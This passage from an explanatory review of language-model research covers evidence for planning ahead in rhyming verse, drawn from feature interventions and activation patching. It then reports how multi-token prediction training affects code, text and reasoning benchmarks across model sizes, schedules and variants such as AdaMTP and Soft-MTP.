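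In their main example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words in between. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

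Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It often wrote a sensible line leading to that word, even when the word didn't rhyme. These injections show what the model can do with a planned word, but not how often it plans one without an injection. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some plans.

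### How widespread is planning in open models?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "a" or "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing them made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often got the article wrong.

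They found much less planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme in the words before it. With the amplification still on, they produced it about as often whether those words came from the original line or the altered one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

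Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) go further in *What's the Plan?*, calling implicit planning universal after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, again including Qwen3. To test for backward planning, they took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models complete what was left. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

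The two results are easier to reconcile if most of the preparation happens near the end of the line. A phrase such as "sun and" strongly suggests "rain", so a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if the model wrote the first half without preparing for a rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line and usually affect the output only near the end of that line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in larger Qwen3 models that seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night", which is planning over a few words rather than a whole line.

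Where the model stores the rhyme also matters. If it only attends back to the first line's last word when it produces the rhyme, altering the hidden state at that word will change the rhyme even without advance planning. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at each position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, and measured how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

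| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

*Share of completions with the new rhyme after replacing the hidden states in all layers, from 100 samples per model.*

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Five of its attention heads did most of the copying of the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of all three families, but in the other two this information had almost no effect. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model works this way. One limitation is that the 100 samples for each model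 came from only five pairs of prompts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond next-token prediction, so its planning may come partly from the later stages. Models without instruction tuning, called base models, provide better evidence about next-token training. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models too, though generally weaker than in the instruction-tuned versions.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it still receives the correct "an" as input and can go on to predict "accountant". With two-token prediction, "accountant" would also be a target at "is", so the loss would directly train the model to represent the noun before choosing the article. None of the four rhyme studies compared models trained with different numbers of targets, so they don't show whether the extra target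 would lead to more planning in verse.

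## Do the gains on small tasks carry over to language models in use?

Some gains carry over, mainly on code, but they appear at different model sizes. Two-token training improved induction only in models of up to 30 million parameters, while multi-token training improved programming only in models with more than a billion. Results on ordinary text are mixed. Many developers now use multi-token prediction, though faster generation is at least as important a reason as better output. None of the studies of these larger models looked for circuits that might link their results to the small experiments.

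### Code gains start above a billion parameters

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code and tested them on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems. The main score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, judged by running its program on test cases. They estimated it from 1,000 attempts at each problem. The same attempts also give pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works. For a problem with $c$ successes in $N$ attempts,

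$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

and the reported score is the average over all problems. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 1% but pass@100 is about 65%.

| Parameters | Code tokens | MBPP, one target | MBPP, two | MBPP, four | HumanEval, one target | HumanEval, four | Layers lost with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 91 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3 of 18 |
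| 0.6 billion | 91 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3 of 27 |
| 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3 of 24 |
| 3 billion | 91 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3 of 36 |
| 6.7 billion | 210 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 3 of 32 |
| 13 billion | 210 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 3 of 40 |

*Scores are pass@1 in percent. The last column gives the layers missing from the route to the next-token output under the equal-parameter rule.*

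The abstract describes the gains at 13 billion parameters as 17% more problems solved on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval, which are relative figures equal to 4.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The gains are still substantial, since on MBPP the four-token model with 6.7 billion parameters matched a next-token model about twice its size.

At 0.3 billion parameters, four-token training reduced pass@100 on MBPP from 29.9% to 20.1%. Both scores are well above zero, so the small models' low scores are not just a result of the test being too hard for them.

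The amount of training data and the share of layers removed also change with model size. The two largest models trained on more than twice as many tokens, so the jump between 3 and 6.7 billion parameters reflects both size and data. But the effect changes from a loss to a gain between 0.6 and 1.3 billion, where the data were the same. Four-token training also removes three layers, which is a larger share of a shallow model. This can't explain the change either, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 11% of its layers and over a third of its MBPP score, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 12.5% of its layers and improved.

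The model size at which the benefit starts is less certain. The study's error bars cover the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the four-token model led by only 0.6 points on MBPP, and at pass@100 it was still slightly behind on both benchmarks.

Gains also depend on the benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter models scored much lower on APPS/Intro, a third set of programming problems. Four-token training lowered pass@1 on this set relative to next-token training, from 2.8% to 1.6% after 200 billion tokens and from 5.4% to 4.3% after a trillion. Six-token training did better than next-token training, so four may be the wrong number of targets for this set.

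### Does the account of induction explain the code results?

Gloeckle and colleagues explain the mismatch by arguing that training a model to predict later tokens stops helping with a simple skill like induction once the model has learned it, but still helps large models with the harder in-context reasoning that code requires.

This account fits the code results more than it explains them. It doesn't predict how large a model must be to learn a given skill, so it could fit a benefit that began at almost any size. If the small code models had improved too, one could have attributed this to simple circuits that were still forming. To turn the account into an explanation, researchers would need to measure separately when each skill becomes learnable, and then show that the benefit appears at that point.

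The two results also conflict less than they seem. The largest model with a clear gain on induction had 30 million parameters, while the smallest code model had 300 million. Between 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, where the two experiments overlap, neither shows a clear benefit. Two-token training, the only kind tested on induction, did very little harm to the small code models on MBPP. It is unclear why a benefit appears again above a billion parameters.

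What counts as a small model may depend on the text. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, so a model with 10 million parameters may have enough capacity to learn a second target, while a model with 300 million parameters trained on code may not. To test this directly, researchers could train models of the same sizes on both kinds of text and measure induction and next-token loss in all of them.

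The account also predicts that the benefit on a skill should fade as a model masters it. HumanEval scores at 7 billion parameters fit this, as does the shrinking MBPP lead described earlier. At pass@1, the four-token model led by 1.2 points after 200 billion tokens and trailed by 0.1 after a trillion. Its lead at pass@100 fell only from 4.1 to 3.2 points. However, any method that merely speeds up learning would show a shrinking lead, whatever circuits it affected. The lead on MBPP also more than doubled between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, so the benefit shows no sign of fading in larger models.

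### Weaker results on ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of natural language. On standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, two-token training made no difference to the average score and four-token training lowered it slightly. They argue that such tests poorly measure how well a model generates text. A model that only compares the probabilities of given answers cannot derail, so a method that prevents derailing would have little effect on its score.

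Multi-token training brought consistent but very small improvements in summarisation, a task that requires generating text. After fine-tuning on eight datasets, the next-token model averaged 26.23 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a summary and a reference. Two-token training added 0.51 points and four-token training added 0.46. With 500 billion training tokens, the gains fell to 0.28 and 0.31.

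GSM8K is closer to the reasoning that the small tasks are meant to represent, because the model writes out its steps before answering. The two-token model led the next-token model early in training but had fallen behind it by 500 billion tokens, and the four-token model was behind throughout. Gloeckle and colleagues interpret the reversal as they do their induction results: predicting later tokens helps a model learn the steps from limited data but hinders it once the right circuits have formed.

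If they are right, the circuits for school maths had formed after 500 billion tokens of ordinary text, whereas those for short Python programs were still incomplete after a trillion tokens of code, since MBPP scores still improved. That is possible, but they didn't examine any circuits in these models, so they don't know when either set formed. The reversal could also come partly from variation between training runs.

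### When the later targets are introduced

Later studies have tested smaller language models and varied when the extra targets apply during training. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* reports experiments on models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, trained on MiniPile, a varied collection of about 1.7 billion tokens. A forward schedule began with next-token prediction and added targets in stages, while a reverse schedule began with all the targets and dropped them in stages until only the next token remained.

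Aynetdinov and Akbik, who also ran that study, then trained a 130-million-parameter model on 10 million words, making ten passes over the text and using at most two targets. This time they added the extra prediction heads on top of a full trunk, so the trunk lost no layers.

| Model and test | Next-token | Multi-token throughout | Forward schedule | Reverse schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, subwords, grammar | 71.8 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
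| 3 billion, subwords, grammar | 74.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| 1.3 billion, bytes, grammar | 67.0 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| 3 billion, bytes, grammar | 71.2 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| 130 million, subwords, grammar | 62.2 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| 130 million, subwords, entity tracking | 13.7 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 18.6 |

*Accuracy in percent. The grammar test is BLiMP, in which a model should give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. The first four rows use four targets and the last two use two.*

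With ordinary subword tokens, next-token training gave the best grammar scores at every size. It also predicted text better. In a check with 10 billion tokens of educational web text, the 1.3-billion-parameter next-token model had a perplexity of 47, compared with 57 for four-token training throughout and 50 for the reverse schedule. These results are compatible with the gains on code at the same size, because Gloeckle and colleagues trained on about 50 times as many tokens as MiniPile contains, and on a different kind of text.

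Some of the detailed grammar scores suggest that the extra targets hurt a model's handling of nearby words more than distant ones. In the 3-billion-parameter subword model, four-token training reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 83.6% to 75.6%, but accuracy on linking pronouns to the words they refer to fell only from 78.8% to 78.4%. Agreement usually involves words that are close together, while a pronoun is often further from the word it refers to. At 1.3 billion parameters, both scores also fell, with a much larger drop in agreement.

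Models that predict single bytes benefited more. Several bytes make up one subword token, so predicting four bytes is much easier than predicting four tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues had found a similar effect at 7 billion parameters, where eight-byte prediction raised MBPP pass@1 from 19.3% to 32.3%, the biggest improvement in their study. They count a token as about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes reach about three tokens ahead. Predicting only the next byte often just requires finishing a word, which may be why adding later bytes helps so much. The developers' models discussed below generally predict tokens, so this result provides little evidence about them.

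In the entity tracking test, a model reads a text that describes changes to things and must say what state they are in afterward. This requires using information from earlier in the text, so the result is the one most like the result on invented names. When Aynetdinov and Akbik halved the vocabulary, two-token training still scored higher, at 16.3% compared with 11.8% for next-token training. But all the scores are low, and every model's score dropped sharply after the first pass over the training data. Two-token training slowed this drop, so it seems to have preserved an ability that repeated data would otherwise have weakened. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the next-token and two-token models had practically the same average scores, 63.6 and 63.8.

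The reverse schedule beat the forward schedule in every row of the table. In the 130-million-parameter model, using two-token prediction for only the first five passes produced the whole gain in entity tracking, and using it for only the last five produced none. This fits the idea that later targets influence what a model learns early on. The reverse schedule may also score better because it ends with next-token prediction, which is what the tests measure. But that can't explain the entity tracking result, because the model trained with two-token prediction throughout did nearly as well.

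Gloeckle and colleagues found a similar advantage for finishing with next-token prediction. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Models pretrained with four-token prediction did better than the model pretrained with next-token prediction, and they did best when fine-tuned to predict only the next token.

### Adding prediction heads after pretraining

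When later targets are added only after pretraining, quality has improved little. Gloeckle and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on 200 billion tokens of code. Next-token prediction scored 39.6% on MBPP and 31.4% on HumanEval at pass@1, while four-token prediction within the same number of layers scored 38.3% and 27.9%. With three extra layers for the additional prediction heads, four-token prediction scored 42.5% and 28.7%, better than next-token prediction on MBPP but worse on HumanEval.

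In *AdaMTP*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs less compute on three pretrained models. They first trained new prediction heads with the rest of the model frozen, then fine-tuned the heads and the model together on 10,000 examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. On all three models, standard four-token fine-tuning gave a lower average score over eight benchmarks than next-token fine-tuning.

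| Model | Next-token | Standard four-token | AdaMTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 |

AdaMTP leaves out later targets that are too hard to predict. It uses the original model to measure the uncertainty about each token and starts a new group of tokens wherever that uncertainty rises sharply. Each position predicts only the tokens that remain in its group. The last position predicts the whole next group, up to the four-token limit.

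In the earlier sequence 1 2 3 4 5 A B C D, the uncertainty jumps at A, so the groups are 1 to 5 and A to D. Standard four-token prediction has ten targets that depend on the choice of A, and AdaMTP keeps only the four at the position of 5. This removes most of the extra weight that Gloeckle and colleagues thought would help at choice points, yet AdaMTP's average scores are higher. This suggests that the extra weight does more harm than good when a pretrained model is fine-tuned in this way. Looking ahead from the position just before the choice may still help, because AdaMTP still trains that position to predict all of A to D.

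AdaMTP's lead over next-token fine-tuning is at most 0.6 points, and the averages are hard to interpret. Gemma's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, rose from 24%, about the level of guessing, to more than 70% with every method. The model can't have learned that much general knowledge from 10,000 examples, so the benchmark probably also measures whether it gives its answer in the expected format. Individual results also vary, and on GSM8K next-token fine-tuning gave Qwen a higher score than AdaMTP did (52.8% versus 50.7%).

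### Which part of the later targets helps?

The noisy part of the gradient that Teoh identified in pretraining also comes from targets that are hard to predict. For one entry in the vocabulary, let $p$ be the probability that a later prediction gives it, and let $q$ be the probability that the same model gives it once it has read the tokens in between. Let $x$ be 1 if that token actually came next and 0 otherwise. The error signal then splits into two parts:

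$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

If a model gives "York" a probability of $p = 0.5$ before it has seen "New" and $q = 0.98$ afterwards, and "York" is correct, the error of −0.5 is the sum of $p - q = -0.48$ and $q - 1 = -0.02$. Nearly all of the error trains the model to make its later prediction earlier. For a surprising word, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.02$, the error of −0.99 is the sum of −0.01 and −0.98, so almost all of it comes from an outcome the model could hardly have predicted even with more text.

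Teoh measured how consistent each part was from one batch of text to another. The second part's signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than the first's at 167 million parameters and 4.6 times lower at 1.2 billion. One would expect this if the model's own errors shrink with scale while the randomness of text does not. A small step along the first part improved next-token prediction, and a step along the second made it worse.

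Soft-MTP is Teoh's name for training the trunk and the prediction heads without the second part. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Parameters | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 47.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 332 million | 50.8 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| 689 million | 54.8 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 1.2 billion | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |

Standard multi-token training trailed next-token training by less as the models grew, and matched it at 1.2 billion parameters. This matches the direction of the trend on code, though the differences are small. Soft-MTP outperformed next-token training at 689 million parameters and above.

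After fine-tuning, models with 1.2 billion parameters scored 47.7% on GSM8K with next-token training, 48.6% with standard multi-token training and 49.7% with Soft-MTP. On MATH-500 they scored 24.8%, 23.2% and 25.0%, respectively. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so the difference between next-token training and Soft-MTP is one problem.

These comparisons hold the amount of text constant but not the amount of computation. With three extra prediction modules, the 1.2-billion-parameter model used 26% more computation per token. A next-token model given the same total computation could have trained on about a quarter more text, which might cancel out gains of one or two points.

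Soft-MTP would probably preserve the benefit on star graphs in the parallel design but lose much of the benefit on induction, though Teoh tested neither task. In the earlier star graph, the second target at node 5 is node 3. Once the model has seen node 9, it can predict 3 almost perfectly by following an edge, so $q$ is close to 1 and Soft-MTP keeps the useful signal. For an invented name, a small model that hasn't learned induction gives B a low probability even after it has seen A, so Soft-MTP removes most of the signal to copy B.

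Mahajan and colleagues proposed another way to deal with unpredictable tokens in 2026, which is to train a model to predict a summary of the text ahead instead of the exact words. Teoh lists this work among several attempts to improve on multi-token prediction with richer targets.

### Why developers use it

By October 2026, multi-token prediction was common in pretraining large models whose developers publish technical reports. Teoh names DeepSeek's V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and cites reports from the Qwen, LongCat, Ling, Xiaomi and MiniMax teams for the sequential design. He describes predicting three extra tokens as common practice, citing Xiaomi, MiniMax and GLM-5 among others. His list includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether they use multi-token prediction.

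Teoh attributes the popularity of multi-token prediction to better performance and faster generation. DeepSeek's V3 report supports the claim about performance. In its comparison, adding a prediction module during training improved most benchmark scores. This is evidence that the method helps models much larger than Teoh's, but the cause of the improvement can't be identified from benchmark scores.

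Multi-token prediction can speed up generation even if it doesn't improve quality. The model accepts only drafted tokens that agree with its own next-token predictions. In Teoh's tests, standard multi-token models generated text 1.7 to 2 times as fast as they did one token at a time. Cui and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.4 times for standard multi-token fine-tuning and up to 2.75 times for AdaMTP. Faster generation also speeds up reinforcement learning, since producing text for the model to learn from is often the slowest step.

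Some design choices suggest that speed is a priority. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a stage after pretraining that brings the later predictions closer to the model's next-token predictions, which makes drafts more likely to be accepted. The reverse schedule gave small models better next-token output than constant multi-token training, but with subword tokens it removed almost all of the speed-up. A developer who wants fast generation therefore has a reason to keep the later targets throughout training, even if dropping them would give slightly better text. Because developers may adopt multi-token prediction for speed, its widespread use is weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

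### Nobody has looked for the circuits

These five studies measure benchmark scores, losses or speed, and none tests for induction heads or a circuit that works back from a goal. Teoh comes closest to examining what changes inside the model. He calculated the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses) of the matrix that converts the final vectors into token scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, the effective rank was 496 after next-token training, 131 after standard multi-token training and 437 with Soft-MTP. The later targets change how a model produces its output, but effective rank does not measure how attention heads move information.

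Researchers could run a first test on the four 7-billion-parameter models that Meta released from the original study, which include both next-token baselines and multi-token versions. They could compare prefix-matching scores in the two kinds of model, then remove the strongest induction heads and see whether the multi-token models' advantage on code disappears. If it remained, the gains on code would need a different explanation from the one proposed for invented names.
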